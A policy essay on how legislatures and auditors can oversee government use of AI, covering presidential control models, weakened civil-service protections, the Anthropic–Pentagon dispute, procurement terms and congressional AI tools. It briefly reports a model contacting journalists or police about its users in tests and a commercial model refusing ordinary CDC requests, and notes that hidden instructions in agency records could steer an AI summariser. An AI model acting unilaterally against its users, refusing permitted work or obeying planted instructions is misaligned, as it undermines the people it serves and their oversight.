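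On 12 August 2019, an intelligence official filed a complaint alleging that President Trump was using his office to seek Ukraine's help in the 2020 election. The official had not witnessed most of the events and relied on accounts from more than half a dozen colleagues. The inspector general for the intelligence agencies judged the complaint credible and urgent, but the acting director of national intelligence did not pass it on to Congress. On 9 September the inspector general told Congress that the complaint existed, and two days later the White House released the aid it had been withholding from Ukraine. *Can Government of and by API Still Be Government ‘for the People’?* (Goodwin and Salem, 2026) credits the disclosure with starting the sustained attention that led to Trump's impeachment, though the press had already reported the hold on the aid and senators were complaining about it.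 The Senate acquitted him. GAO concluded in January 2020 that the budget office had broken the law by withholding the aid.

The White House got around Sandy's objection by having someone else sign. The disclosure was much harder to get around, because the White House could not make Congress forget what it had learned. But the disclosure depended on many people each seeing part of the story and talking to one another.

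Officials often keep quiet. Thousands of people belonged to the Border Patrol's secret Facebook group, and the early legal doubts about Robodebt stayed inside the departments.

### A president's preferences in every decision

In his lecture *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, Rozenshtein (2025) thinks AI could end presidents' frustration at giving orders that are not carried out. Harry Truman predicted that Dwight Eisenhower, a general, would have this problem in the Oval Office. The title refers to the unitary executive theory, which holds that all executive power belongs to the president, who must therefore be able to control everyone who uses it. Rozenshtein argues that the real limit on presidents has been practical. One person cannot supervise nearly three million employees, and career officials can delay an order, misread it or not know what the president wants.

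Under his proposal, the White House trains a model on the president's speeches, executive orders and social media posts. Agencies run every memo and recommendation through the model, which checks whether each one fits the president's priorities. The model also produces an opinion on matters the president has never considered, such as the labelling of organic food. From time to time, aides show the president a sample of the model's answers and correct any that are wrong.

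In *Executive Power in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, an interview with Rozenshtein, Harvard law professor Jack Goldsmith questions how a model could learn preferences that are unstable, as Trump's often are, and whether the government is competent to build it within three to five years. Rozenshtein concedes that an all-knowing system is a thought experiment, but says the model only has to represent the president better than the present chain of subordinates does. He expects it to work first in routine decisions. For example, an agency could score every asylum application with a model, and a president could adjust it to make approvals rarer or more common nationwide.

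This more modest version is convincing because it requires only one shared setting, such as a fraud threshold, and a White House that knows who can change it. It doesn't depend on a model of the president's mind. With human adjudicators, a president who wanted fewer approvals would have to persuade or replace hundreds of people.

DiNapoli (2026), in *The Inevitable Presidential AI Model*, expects presidents to gain more from using AI to gather information from agencies than from using it to impose their preferences on them. He imagines a single model in the Oval Office that draws on data from across the government and advises the president directly. Congress could make the model's funding conditional on keeping its prompts, outputs and logs, but the president might claim that these were privileged. Either way, only the White House would learn more about the agencies.

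### Will AI refuse or report anything?

In *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (2026) argue that AI agents that take over officials' tasks will, by default, lack a human's reasons to refuse an unlawful order. A human subordinate may refuse because she has moral objections, because the law protects her if she refuses, or because a later administration could prosecute her if she obeys. They expect developers to optimise AI agents for obedience, and the government to insist that the agents keep secrets. They point out that the public learned about the My Lai massacre and the abuses at Abu Ghraib only because people spoke up. Leaders who know that AI agents will obey and keep secrets may give them their most controversial work.

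The arithmetic for complaints also applies to reports by staff. If 20 people know about an abuse and each has an independent 5% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 64%. If AI agents do most of the work and only three people know, the chance falls to 14%. The drop could be larger in practice because officials influence one another, as the Ukraine complaint shows. Three people who never meet anyone else involved may not realise that they have seen anything wrong.

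The argument depends heavily on the words "by default", because AI does not have to be obedient. Commercial models already refuse some requests. Anthropic reported in May 2025 that its model Claude Opus 4 sometimes wrote to journalists or the police about apparent fraud by its users, in invented test scenarios where it had access to email and instructions to act boldly. An agency that handles secrets would want a supplier to remove that behaviour. O'Keefe and colleagues are therefore probably right that governments will buy obedient AI if no law says otherwise.

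AI agents can also leave better evidence than people do. An official may give an employee a spoken order that nobody records, but an instruction to an agent is text that a computer can store. If the agency keeps that text, investigators who have a reason to look may be able to prove afterwards who ordered what.

### Whose agent is it?

Goldsmith asks why any of this is necessarily bad. "The president's elected; the bureaucracy isn't," he says, and if an AI system also obeys the law, he sees no reason to call the result a dictatorship. An agency that does what elected leaders want has less drift, which has always been the goal in theories of oversight. Rozenshtein replies that people should imagine the same power in the hands of a president they dislike. He admits that the dispute then comes down to what one thinks of the unitary executive.

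It matters to a legislature which elected leader the AI system follows. Suppose a statute calls for a 45% cut in emissions, but the agency's staff think 30% is enough. Suppose also that the staff's views now count for 70% of the result and the president's for 30%, and that with AI the staff's share falls to 10%.

| The president wants | Result now | Gap from the statute | Result with AI | Gap from the statute |
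|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 34.5% | 10.5 points | 43.5% | 1.5 points |
| 60% | 39% | 6 points | 57% | 12 points |

An obedient agency nearly eliminates drift from the statute when the president supports it, but doubles the drift when the president wants something else. The staff in this example never agreed with Congress either, but their resistance happened to push policy in the opposite direction from the president. Statutes usually outlast the president who signed them, so it is common for a president to want something different from what the statute requires.

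In a parliamentary system, the legislature and the executive are usually more closely aligned. But members of parliament who want to scrutinise their own side's ministers, as Pieter Omtzigt did over childcare benefits, would get no help from an AI system that follows only the minister's instructions.

### The human check is weaker than it was

The comparison so far has assumed that officials can refuse orders or report abuse without losing their jobs. This became less true for many senior US officials in 2026. In February, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) published a rule for Schedule Policy/Career, a new class of career jobs that influence policy. The Congressional Research Service's *Schedule Policy/Career* (2026) explains that people in these jobs lose the right to advance notice of dismissal and to appeal to an independent board.

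They also can no longer take complaints of retaliation for whistleblowing to the Office of Special Counsel, an outside body that investigates them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Eases Path to Firing Federal Workers in Landmark Rule*. Each agency must set up its own process instead. Retaliation is still forbidden, and OPM's director, Scott Kupor, says that "the whistleblower protections are there". But an official punished for telling Congress that her agency had misused a fraud model would have to complain to that same agency.

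The government's argument for the rule resembles Goldsmith's reply. In its announcement, OPM argues that people who shape policy should be accountable for results and that the old procedures made dismissals for poor performance very rare. The rule bans loyalty tests and political patronage.

On 3 June Trump moved about 8,000 employees into the new class, far fewer than the 50,000 his administration first estimated. *Inside the Implementation of Schedule Policy/Career* (Bednar, 2026) reports that 97% of the positions are at or above the top grade of the general pay scale, and that many involve procurement, staffing and budgets. The list also includes lawyers and scientists. People in these jobs are among the most likely to know what a supplier promised, or who asked for a threshold to change. Bednar expects more transfers. By August the State Department was looking for more jobs to convert,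 according to *State Department expands push to reclassify employees as at-will workers* (Heckman, 2026). Unions and other groups are challenging the rule in court.

Nobody has measured how much this discourages disclosure. If it lowered each official's chance of reporting an abuse from 5% to 2%, the chance that at least one of 20 informed officials would report it would fall from 64% to 33%. With only three informed officials, each with a 2% chance of reporting, it would be 6%. A current dispute suggests that job protection matters. Seven former Environmental Protection Agency employees who lost their jobs after signing a public statement of dissent allege that the agency picked them out because they had fewer protections than other signatories (Wagner, 2026, *Fired EPA dissenters sue for reinstatement, alleging First Amendment violations*).

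*Trump v. Slaughter* weakened a different group, the commissioners who run agencies such as the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Congress had allowed presidents to remove them only for a good reason, such as neglect of duty, and the Supreme Court had upheld this in 1935. In June 2026 it overruled that decision, six to three. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that officials must be removable to remain "accountable to the President, and the President to the people" (quoted in Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump’s dismissal powers*). On this view, drift means departing from what the president wants, which includes siding with Congress against the president.

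The ruling strictly covers only the FTC's commissioners but may have implications for career staff, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). The administration has already dismissed some career employees by citing the president's powers under Article II of the Constitution, but lower courts have resisted. In October Judge Jesse Furman held that such dismissals violate civil service law and the separation of powers (Wagner, 2026, *Judge: ‘Article II’ firings violate separation of powers, civil service law*). In early December another judge let a dismissed immigration judge's case go ahead (Wagner, 2026, *Judge allows challenge to Trump administration’s Article II firing of immigration judge*).

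### Systems that follow the law or report to legislators

If staff are refusing orders less often, AI systems might refuse some instead. Several legal scholars propose "law-following AI", which would refuse unlawful instructions the way current models refuse to help with some crimes. Rozenshtein likes the idea but warns that nobody yet knows how to teach a model what following the law means.

The law is often unclear or harsh. An AI system that followed the law would have demanded full repayment of childcare benefits for as long as the Dutch courts upheld that requirement. It would have been more useful against Australia's Robodebt scheme, but only if it had followed one government lawyer's cautious advice rather than the assurances of the departments running the scheme. Refusal is most realistic where a rule is definite, such as a ban on opening a particular database without a warrant.

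Somebody also has to decide which reading of the law the system follows. If the Justice Department's lawyers decide, the system will follow the president's reading. If suppliers decide, private companies will limit what an elected government may do, as Anthropic did when it refused to let the Defense Department use its model Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The department responded by labelling the company a supply-chain risk. Goodwin and Salem, who work for a group that favours stronger regulation, are troubled that the limit came from a company's resolve rather than a statute. They want Congress to legislate on such uses and career officials to warn it about new ones. Congress has the best claim to write the rules, but a president can veto them, and courts would still have to settle what they mean.

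O'Keefe and colleagues also ask whether systems could report abuses to Congress, send committees live updates or comply with subpoenas automatically. A system left to judge what counts as abuse would probably raise too many false alarms. Suppose it monitors 10 million decisions a year, of which 100 are abusive. If it reports 99 of those and wrongly reports one in 1,000 of the rest, committees would receive about 10,100 reports, of which roughly 1 in 100 would be genuine. The reports would also lack one reason legislators have to believe a human whistleblower, who risks a career by reporting.

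Reporting plain facts is more promising. A system could notify Congress whenever someone changes a fraud threshold, switches to a new model or turns off human review, without deciding whether the change is lawful. Congress set a precedent in 2022 when it required the White House budget office to publish online the documents that release money to agencies, which would make a hold like the one on Ukraine's aid easier to spot. The office took the website down in March 2025 and restored it that summer only after watchdog groups sued and won.

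A duty to send such notices would probably survive *Slaughter*. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Supreme Court has never questioned Congress's power to set general procedures for agencies' work. The notices should go to GAO and the minority party as well as committee chairs, since a majority may not want to embarrass its own president. Congress would also need a way to check that agencies were using the systems that send the notices. As Ontario's audit suggests, an official who wants to avoid a report could do the work on an unapproved AI website.

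## Correction and punishment: budgets, dismissal and suppliers' contracts

A legislature that finds a fault in an agency can amend the law, cut or restrict the agency's funds, press for dismissals, or order the agency to repay people. In the 2010s the US Congress tried most of these on the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), in a dispute over a list that staff had written and applied by hand.

### How Congress punished the IRS

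In 2010 IRS staff in Cincinnati began setting aside applications for tax-exempt status from groups with "Tea Party" or similar words in their names. Lois Lerner, the senior manager responsible, learned of this in June 2011 and had the criteria changed. Staff found the new wording too broad and changed it in January 2012 without senior approval. Managers had to correct the criteria again that May. The Treasury's inspector general for tax reported this in May 2013, and in 2017 he reported that staff had also used terms associated with the left to pick out groups.

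The acting commissioner resigned the day after the 2013 report, and Lerner retired that September. The House held her in contempt for refusing to answer questions, but the Justice Department declined to prosecute. Congress barred the IRS from spending money to single out groups for their beliefs, and in 2015 it made acting for a political purpose grounds for dismissal. It also cut the agency's budget for 2015 by $346 million. In that year's filing season, 37% of callers seeking help reached a person, down from about 71% a year earlier. Unlike the spending ban, the budget cut mostly hurt taxpayers who had nothing to do with the misconduct.

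### The same sanctions on an automated agency

When Congress amends a law, an agency staffed by people has to write guidance and retrain its officials. Programmers can put a precise new rule into a fixed-rule program in days. A predictive model is harder to change because it learned from cases that officials decided under the old law, and they haven't decided any under the new one yet. The agency may need people to decide the new cases until there are enough to retrain the model.

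Engstrom doubts that legislators will pass many laws specifically about government AI. They hear a success story with every failure, and a definition of AI is likely to be either too narrow to include crude but harmful programs or so broad that it covers most of what government does. Legislators can avoid having to define AI by regulating the decision instead of the technology. For example, a law that forbids an agency to demand back a year's benefits over a small shortfall applies equally to caseworkers and software.

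Restricting funds may work better on software than on people. A system often has its own contract, so Congress can restrict money for that system specifically in a spending bill, as a House committee tried to do with Medicare's WISeR trial. A general budget cut is riskier. Suppose an agency spends $40 million of its $100 million budget on a software contract with fixed payments, and the rest on staff. If Congress cuts the budget by 10%, the agency has to take the whole $10 million from staff, cutting their funding by a sixth. Those cuts may fall on the people who review the system's decisions and answer complaints.

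The threat of dismissal works only on the officials who choose a program, configure it or keep it running, and only if investigators can prove which of them was responsible. The decision to keep a faulty system is often the easiest of the three to prove, because an audit or a legal opinion records when the agency was warned. US agencies must already tell Congress within 180 days how they will respond to GAO's recommendations. If the law also required them to name the official who decided to keep a system running, a committee would know whom to blame if the warning proved right.

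Punishment over Australia's Robodebt scheme came late. In September 2024, nine years after staff began averaging incomes on a large scale, the Australian Public Service Commission announced that 12 current and former officials had breached the code of conduct a total of 97 times. It could fine or demote only those who still worked for the government. Officials who expect to leave government before anyone investigates have little reason to fear such penalties, whether or not software is involved.

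Repayment should be easier after automation, since a computer can recalculate every case if the agency has kept correct data, but somebody still has to decide to do it. In 2015, Michigan stopped letting its MiDAS program make fraud findings alone. The state agreed to a $20 million settlement with people it had wrongly accused only in 2022, after its Supreme Court ruled that they could seek damages.

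### How far one correction reaches

Suppose a mistaken circular has misled all 1,000 officers in an agency that decides 1,000,000 cases a year. Retraining 50 officers a week would take 20 weeks, during which those still waiting would decide about 200,000 cases the old way. If 5% of the officers later slipped back into the old practice, as the IRS staff did, they would decide another 50,000 cases a year wrongly. If the agency used a shared program instead, and a fix took two weeks to write and test, the program would decide about 38,000 cases the old way in that time, and nobody could slip back afterward without changing the code.

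A mistake in the fix would also reach everyone. If it affected every case and went unnoticed for three months, more decisions would be wrong than during the slow retraining. The agency should therefore test the corrected version on stored cases before using it.

These figures cover only cases the agency has not yet decided. A correction may do little for people a system has already assessed, as a dispute in Houston shows.

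### The Houston teachers

The *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas describes how Houston's school district rated its teachers from 2011 to 2015. A statistical model from the software company SAS compared the progress of a teacher's students in standardised tests with the state average. It divided the difference by its standard error, a measure of the estimate's uncertainty. Teachers who scored below −2 received the lowest of five ratings. A score of −2.01 therefore earned a worse rating than −1.99, although an expert for the teachers saw no meaningful difference between them.

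The district wanted to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective. It kept between 75% and 80% of them in each of three years, but the school board judged principals partly on progress towards the goal.

SAS kept its formulas secret even from the district, which never checked the scores or paid anyone else to check them. The teachers' expert had far more access to the code than any teacher did and still could not reproduce the scores. Under Texas law, a teacher facing dismissal may cross-examine the witnesses against her. She could ask a principal why he had marked her lessons down, but nobody at the hearing could show her how the software had calculated her score.

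The district also admitted that it would not promptly correct a score it knew was wrong. To change one teacher's score, SAS would have to rerun the analysis for the whole district, which might change other teachers' scores. The contract also required the district, not SAS, to pay for the rerun. As a result, individual errors stayed in place. By contrast, if a principal makes a mistake about one teacher, the district can correct it without changing anyone else's record.

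In May 2017 Judge Stephen Smith allowed the teachers' claim of unfair procedure to go to trial. He relied on an earlier case in which two air traffic controllers lost their jobs over drug tests and could not have their samples retested because the samples had been destroyed. He rejected their other claims, including that the scores were irrational, because the Constitution lets governments use "blunt tools". He also refused to make SAS reveal its formulas. He wrote that when secret formulas prevent a fair hearing, the proper remedy is to "overturn the policy, while leaving the trade secrets intact".

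Correcting the problem took more than three years. The union sued in 2014, the district ended its contract with SAS in 2016, and the two sides settled in October 2017 (Loewus 2017, *Houston District Settles Lawsuit With Teachers' Union Over Value-Added Scores*). The district agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores they could not independently check. The American Federation of Teachers, the national union, said this ended the practice in Houston because the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the court's standard.

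The settlement protected teachers from future dismissals but did not reverse earlier departures. The local union's president identified 12 members whom the district had moved to dismiss over low scores between 2012 and 2014. All 12 resigned, retired or moved to other jobs before formal proceedings, and dozens of other teachers accepted severance packages. The lawsuit asked only for an end to the practice, not for damages, so even a complete victory would not have restored anyone's job. Nobody outside SAS found out whether the scores had been calculated correctly.

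### What a contract has to allow

An agency can order its own staff to hand over their instructions and files. When it buys an AI system, its access to such material depends largely on what the supplier has agreed to. For US federal agencies, the main guidance on these agreements is memorandum M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025). Vought issued it in April 2025 alongside his rules on high-impact AI. It is firm on some of the terms an overseer needs and weak on others.

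| What an overseer needs | What the memorandum tells agencies |
|---|---|
| Tests of the system by the agency | Required. The supplier must give access and time, and should not see the test data |
| Test results for auditors and legislators | The contract must not stop the agency from sharing results internally. Nothing about sharing them outside |
| Documents on how the system works | Encouraged, where appropriate |
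| Logs of individual decisions | No specific duty to keep them |
| Warning of new features | Agencies should consider asking for it, where relevant |
| A return to the old version if a new one performs badly | Encouraged |
| A way to change suppliers | Required, for example through rights to move data and models |

A contract on these terms would have let Houston's school district test the scores on its own data. But the memorandum applies only to federal agencies, and would not have given a teacher or her lawyer any right to the results.

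The weak terms on updates matter most, because test results apply only to the version the agency tested, and auditors cannot rerun an old decision unless the contract guarantees access to the logs and the old version. Suppliers may reasonably object that they cannot keep every old version running for every customer. A legislature could limit the duty to keep old versions available to systems that decide cases about people, and set a period, such as three years, that gives auditors time to begin a review.

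The memorandum does not cover national security systems, the intelligence agencies or common commercial products in which AI is only one feature, such as a word processor. It applies to contracts that agencies put out for bids from the end of September 2025, and to older ones only when an agency extends them. Vought does not mention GAO or Congress among those who may examine a system. Larger federal contracts usually include a clause that lets GAO inspect records directly related to the contract, but GAO has mainly used it to check costs and payments. The clause doesn't clearly entitle GAO to run a supplier's model on cases that GAO chooses.

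Congress could close this gap by requiring every contract for a high-impact system to give GAO and inspectors general the same testing rights as the agency. Auditors could promise to keep trade secrets confidential, as they already do with classified and tax records. Some suppliers might raise their prices or refuse to sell, as the teachers' union believed would happen in Houston. Congress could then choose openly between the product and a fair hearing.

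Contracts also let the government punish suppliers, who care about losing money. If a supplier loses a tenth of its fee when its error rate passes an agreed limit, for example, it has a reason to find errors early. The memorandum encourages tying payment to performance in this way. Such terms are useful only if the agency considered accuracy when it chose the supplier. In Ontario's purchase of AI scribes, accuracy made up 4% of the score.

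### When the supplier sets the limits

Contracts can restrict the agency as well as the supplier. The largest dispute over such limits, between the Defense Department and Anthropic, began in late 2025. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the dispute's history. The department had used a government version of Anthropic's model Claude since March 2025, under terms that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. That autumn it asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance that AI makes possible.

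On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. He threatened to label it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or to invoke a law that would compel it to supply Claude without the limits. The company refused, and on 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two different statutes, and the courts disagreed. In August Judge Rita Lin ruled in California that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticising it. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation made under the other statute by two votes to one. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports the majority's view that the restrictions and the unresolved dispute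 could make Claude unreliable in military operations. The dissenting judge said the law was not aimed at a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

Lin's ruling remains in effect. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the Washington case in October, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed several pro-executive rulings since 2018. Neither ruling settles whether a supplier ought to set such limits. Lin accepted that the department may choose whichever supplier it likes.

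Thayer (2026) argues against the company in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration. He says the California decision gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a critical supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. A legislature could reasonably share this worry. If Congress authorised a programme and a company's terms prevented it, voters could not remove the company's executives. Restrictions can also obstruct ordinary work by accident. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic and its partners arranged suitable access.

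But Congress doesn't make the decision under "all lawful uses" either, because where the law is unclear, the department's own lawyers decide what is lawful, often in secret. Goodwin and Salem object that contract negotiations are replacing legislation and public rulemaking as the way government settles such questions. Their objection applies to both sides' terms, since Congress voted on neither the company's two limits nor the department's demand to remove them.

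The limits were a weaker safeguard than the publicity suggests. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that they existed only in the written agreement. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or directly see how the department used Claude. If officials had broken the agreement, the company might never have known, and so might have been unable to tell a committee. The limits also applied to only one supplier, and Hegseth said that the department had many others that had never raised such concerns.

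The quarrel was more useful to Congress as a fire alarm. It revealed that the department wanted to remove any contractual bar on two very controversial uses, though that doesn't prove it planned either. Anthropic's objection also met one of Lupia and McCubbins's tests for a believable complaint, because it was expensive to make. Refusing put at risk an agreement with the department worth up to $200 million and much of the company's other business. But this kind of alarm depends on a supplier being willing to lose a customer, and the punishment that followed may discourage other suppliers from objecting.

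Congress has a precedent for taking over such decisions. Section 889 of a 2018 defence law barred agencies from buying certain Chinese companies' telecommunications equipment, and officials then wrote the detailed purchasing rules. Goodwin and Salem suggest a similar law that would either ban contractors from supplying AI for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, or make the department certify that it does not use AI for them. A ban would bind every supplier and would still apply after a contract ended. Certification alone would have the same weakness as Anthropic's terms unless an auditor could check it.

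### Can the agency switch the system off?

The order to stop using Claude also showed how hard it is to remove a system that an agency relies on. The government gave itself up to six months to phase Claude out of defence work and, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, required Anthropic to keep supplying the model meanwhile. Goodwin and Salem take the delay as a sign that security was not the main motive. They also point out that ending one contract does not remove Claude, because Palantir, Microsoft and Amazon build it into products that agencies use, and that nobody could reliably identify all the software that programmers wrote with its help. The software problem matters less, because such software keeps running without Claude.

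The Defense Department could at least turn to another supplier. A benefits agency whose only alternative is its former workforce is in a worse position. Suppose it has kept 100 of its 1,000 officers, who can each decide 1,000 cases a year. If a legislature orders the system off for six months, 500,000 claims arrive, the officers decide 50,000, and 450,000 people wait. Legislators who know this will hesitate to give the order, even when the system is clearly making mistakes, and the agency's managers know they will. In the old agency, suspending 20 officers who had misread a rule would have added about 2% to everyone else's work.

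The Regulatory Review warns that US agencies are losing a generation of expert staff as they automate, and recommends that they plan in advance how to retire each system. The plan could include keeping an earlier version that the agency can return to, but keeping people who know the work is harder. An agency with a million cases a year could have ten officers decide a random 1% of them without seeing the system's answer. These officers could not replace the system in an emergency, but they could train the people who would have to, and auditors could examine every case where the officers' decision differed from the system's.

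## How legislatures and auditors use AI themselves

Patrols are expensive partly because staff spend so much time reading about programmes where nothing is wrong. If a language model can answer questions about a 200-page preamble within minutes, a committee can look for trouble in more places without waiting for a complaint. Caputo argues that Congress could then rely less on fire alarms. The gain would be largest where nobody has a reason to complain, such as when an agency is too lenient with nursing homes.

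Reading the rules is only part of the work, though. Suppose a committee's staff have 5,000 hours a year to check new rules, and one rule in ten has a problem worth pursuing. If pursuing a problem takes 200 hours of letters, meetings and interviews, that adds an average of 20 hours per rule.

| Hours to read one rule | Average hours per rule, with follow-up | Rules checked in a year | Problems pursued |
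|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 60 | 83 | 8 |
| 10 | 30 | 167 | 17 |
| 0 | 20 | 250 | 25 |

Cutting reading time by three-quarters doubles the number of problems the committee can pursue. Even if reading took no time, that number would only triple, because officials would still take just as long to answer letters. Using AI also would not earn legislators more credit from voters for routinely checking on agencies.

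### Caputo's query tool

Caputo proposes a tool that would let congressional staff ask questions in ordinary language about the records behind major rules. A database would hold each rule together with the evidence, comments and analysis that the agency compiled. Staff could ask, for example, which assumptions drive a cost estimate, what alternatives the agency considered, or which words in the statute it is relying on.

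Staff could also ask how a rule's benefits depend on the agency's assumptions. Suppose a rule costs $1 billion now and prevents 200 deaths in 20 years, and the agency values each life saved at $10 million. The benefit is $2 billion, but economists discount future benefits. At 3% a year, it is worth 2 / 1.03²⁰, or about $1.1 billion today, which is more than the rule costs. At 7%, it is worth about $0.5 billion, which is less. The benefit equals the cost at a rate of about 3.5%. Legislators who aren't economists can still have a view on how much deaths in 20 years should count, but they need to know that the case for the rule depends on it.

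The tool would also learn what each member cares about and alert her to relevant rules. Caputo's example is a rule whose interpretation of "stationary source" expands or shrinks an agency's power over pollution. Congress could respond straight away instead of learning about the problem from a lawsuit years later. However, alerts based on members' existing interests would still miss neglected subjects, so the tool should also flag some rules at random.

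The tool's most serious weakness would be missing records. Caputo acknowledges that agencies mostly control the records Congress relies on. The tool would also miss any threshold or prompt that an agency changed without making a rule, unless Congress also required agencies to hand over those settings.

The tool might also invent answers. Staff can check an answer that cites a page, but an answer that something is absent from the record has no page to cite. If the tool wrongly reports that an agency never considered a cheaper alternative, a member who repeats the claim at a hearing may be embarrassed by an official who has the page showing that it did. GAO could measure this risk by asking the tool about 200 facts that each appear once in a long record and publishing how many it misses.

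An agency could also write its record to influence the AI tool that summarises it. It could repeat its favourite argument in every chapter and mention a weak assumption once, in an appendix. AI makes it easy to add another thousand pages. Somebody could even hide instructions in a document that tell an AI system to ignore certain objections. Agencies already write selectively for human readers, but a member's staff may be less suspicious of a summary from their own software than of the agency's own account.

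Congress would at least have to run the tool itself. Caputo suggests that GAO, the Congressional Research Service and the Congressional Budget Office could build and maintain it. He also suggests that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation could supply independent analysis. That is a weaker idea because the center is in the Commerce Department, which is part of the executive branch.

### What Congress has so far

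Congress has so far adopted general-purpose chatbots, mainly for office work. The House limited staff to the paid version of ChatGPT in June 2023 and banned Microsoft's Copilot in March 2024, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2024). FedScoop reported that the House reversed the ban eighteen months later and announced Copilot for 6,000 staff, to "better serve constituents and streamline workflows". The House Chief Administrative Officer's *Semiannual Report* (2026) records that all House staff got access to a secure chatbot in June 2026. The same office is building a protected space where staff can try more advanced uses.

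The Senate approved ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot for use with its data in March 2026. According to 404 Media's *Here's the Memo Approving Gemini, ChatGPT, and Copilot* (2026), each employee could have a free licence for either ChatGPT or Gemini, and could also use Copilot. The memo suggested using Copilot to draft documents, summarise information, prepare briefings and do research. According to The Spokesman-Review's *ChatGPT, other chatbots approved for official use in the Senate*, it was unclear how committee aides who handle classified material should use the chatbots.

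The office of Julie Fedorchak, a Republican House member from North Dakota, has built something a little like Caputo's tool. She told Quartz (2026) that her staff used ChatGPT to make a searchable database of legislation and constituents' material, and that it writes briefing memos from the database. By her own estimate, this saves her staff "dozens and dozens of hours" a week, though they may spend that time answering constituents instead of questioning agencies.

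Many offices are further behind. Wilson (2026), who trains congressional staff to use AI, told a House subcommittee in March that staff in every training session say they feel behind and unsure what the rules permit. She asked for $500,000 to speed up the House's purchasing and security reviews. Committees do most of the House's oversight, and they must write a plan for using AI before they can get Copilot licences, according to the Committee on House Administration.

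### Audit institutions' own tools

GAO listed ten of its own AI uses in March 2026, five of them in operation. One searches the audits of organisations that spend federal grants and predicts where problems will occur. The other four group public comments by theme, turn documents into tables, find clauses in legislation that require a GAO audit, and summarise a staff survey. These tools help auditors decide where to look and reduce their clerical work. GAO's general-purpose AI assistant for staff was still a prototype. According to FedScoop, Gene Dodaro, GAO's previous head, had told a House subcommittee that GAO would share a model for searching its reports with Congress once it was satisfied with the model.

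GAO's *AI Strategy* (2026), published in August, rates the agency "foundational" or "developing", the lower two of three levels, in all five areas it assesses. Data and infrastructure get the lowest rating. GAO plans to develop measures of results before its 2027 update. Staff must review anything a model writes for an audit, trace it to a source that others can verify, and disclose that they used AI. GAO also says that AI cannot replace site visits and other first-hand evidence.

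These limits slow auditors down but make sense for their work. The State Comptroller of Israel (2026), also president of EUROSAI, the European organisation of audit institutions, warned in May that an audit may be hard to defend legally if nobody can trace how the AI reached its conclusions. An agency that disputes a finding will ask for the evidence, and it can fairly reject a model's score. Auditors can avoid this problem by using AI to choose files and then basing their findings on what the files contain.

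Other audit institutions are at a similar stage. Heyaca and Pallotta (2026) consulted 15 institutions in 14 countries and the European Union for the OECD's *The state of artificial intelligence in public audit*. Digital Watch's *OECD finds audit institutions are building AI capacity but struggling to scale* reports that 67% had an AI strategy, 80% had internal guidelines and 87%, or 13 of the 15, had at least one tool in production. One working tool was enough to count towards the last figure, and many of the tools were small or still in testing. The survey found a gap between pilots and regular use at scale, with scattered data and a shortage of technical staff among the main reasons. Fifteen institutions are too few to represent the world's auditors, and those without any AI had less reason to take part.

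### Brazil's tender checks

Brazil's Federal Court of Accounts (TCU) is an audit institution that assists the Brazilian Congress. Since early 2017 it has used a program called Alice to check the hundreds of tender notices that public bodies publish each day for signs of irregularities, according to TCU's *Artificial Intelligence boosts productivity in the Federal Court of Accounts*. Alice alerts auditors daily, so they can question a purchase before the government signs a contract, when correcting it is still cheap.

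Menezes (2022) found that Alice helped TCU prevent about R$291 million of improper spending from 2017 to 2020. But the alerts rarely led to anyone being held accountable for fraud or corruption. This may partly reflect Alice's success, since stopping a purchase early leaves less wrongdoing to punish, but it also means that officials who try to rig a tender risk little more than losing the tender.

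The comptroller's office in Brazil's executive branch also uses Alice, and its figure is much larger. OECD OPSI's *Robot Alice* reports that alerts led to more than R$9.7 billion in tenders being suspended or cancelled between 2019 and 2022. That is the full value of the purchases, many of which may have gone ahead later in corrected form. The office used its own method to estimate the financial benefit at R$1.3 billion, about 13% of the full value.

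People still do much of the work. According to TCU's *Tecnologia da Informação*, its auditors used Alice to help with an eleven-month review of technology purchases that ended in February 2023. They examined 95 tenders worth over R$6 billion, an average of about two tenders a week.

A newer version, Alice 360, examines individual items for signs such as inflated prices. TCU's *ALICE 360 V2* (2025) describes a pilot with eight organisations that analysed 1.5 million items a month and, by TCU's own figures, made auditors four times as productive. At that volume, auditors could struggle to check every alert. If the program flagged 1% of items and each alert took half an hour to check, the checks would take 7,500 hours a month, the work of about 47 full-time staff.

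### Can overseers keep up with the executive?

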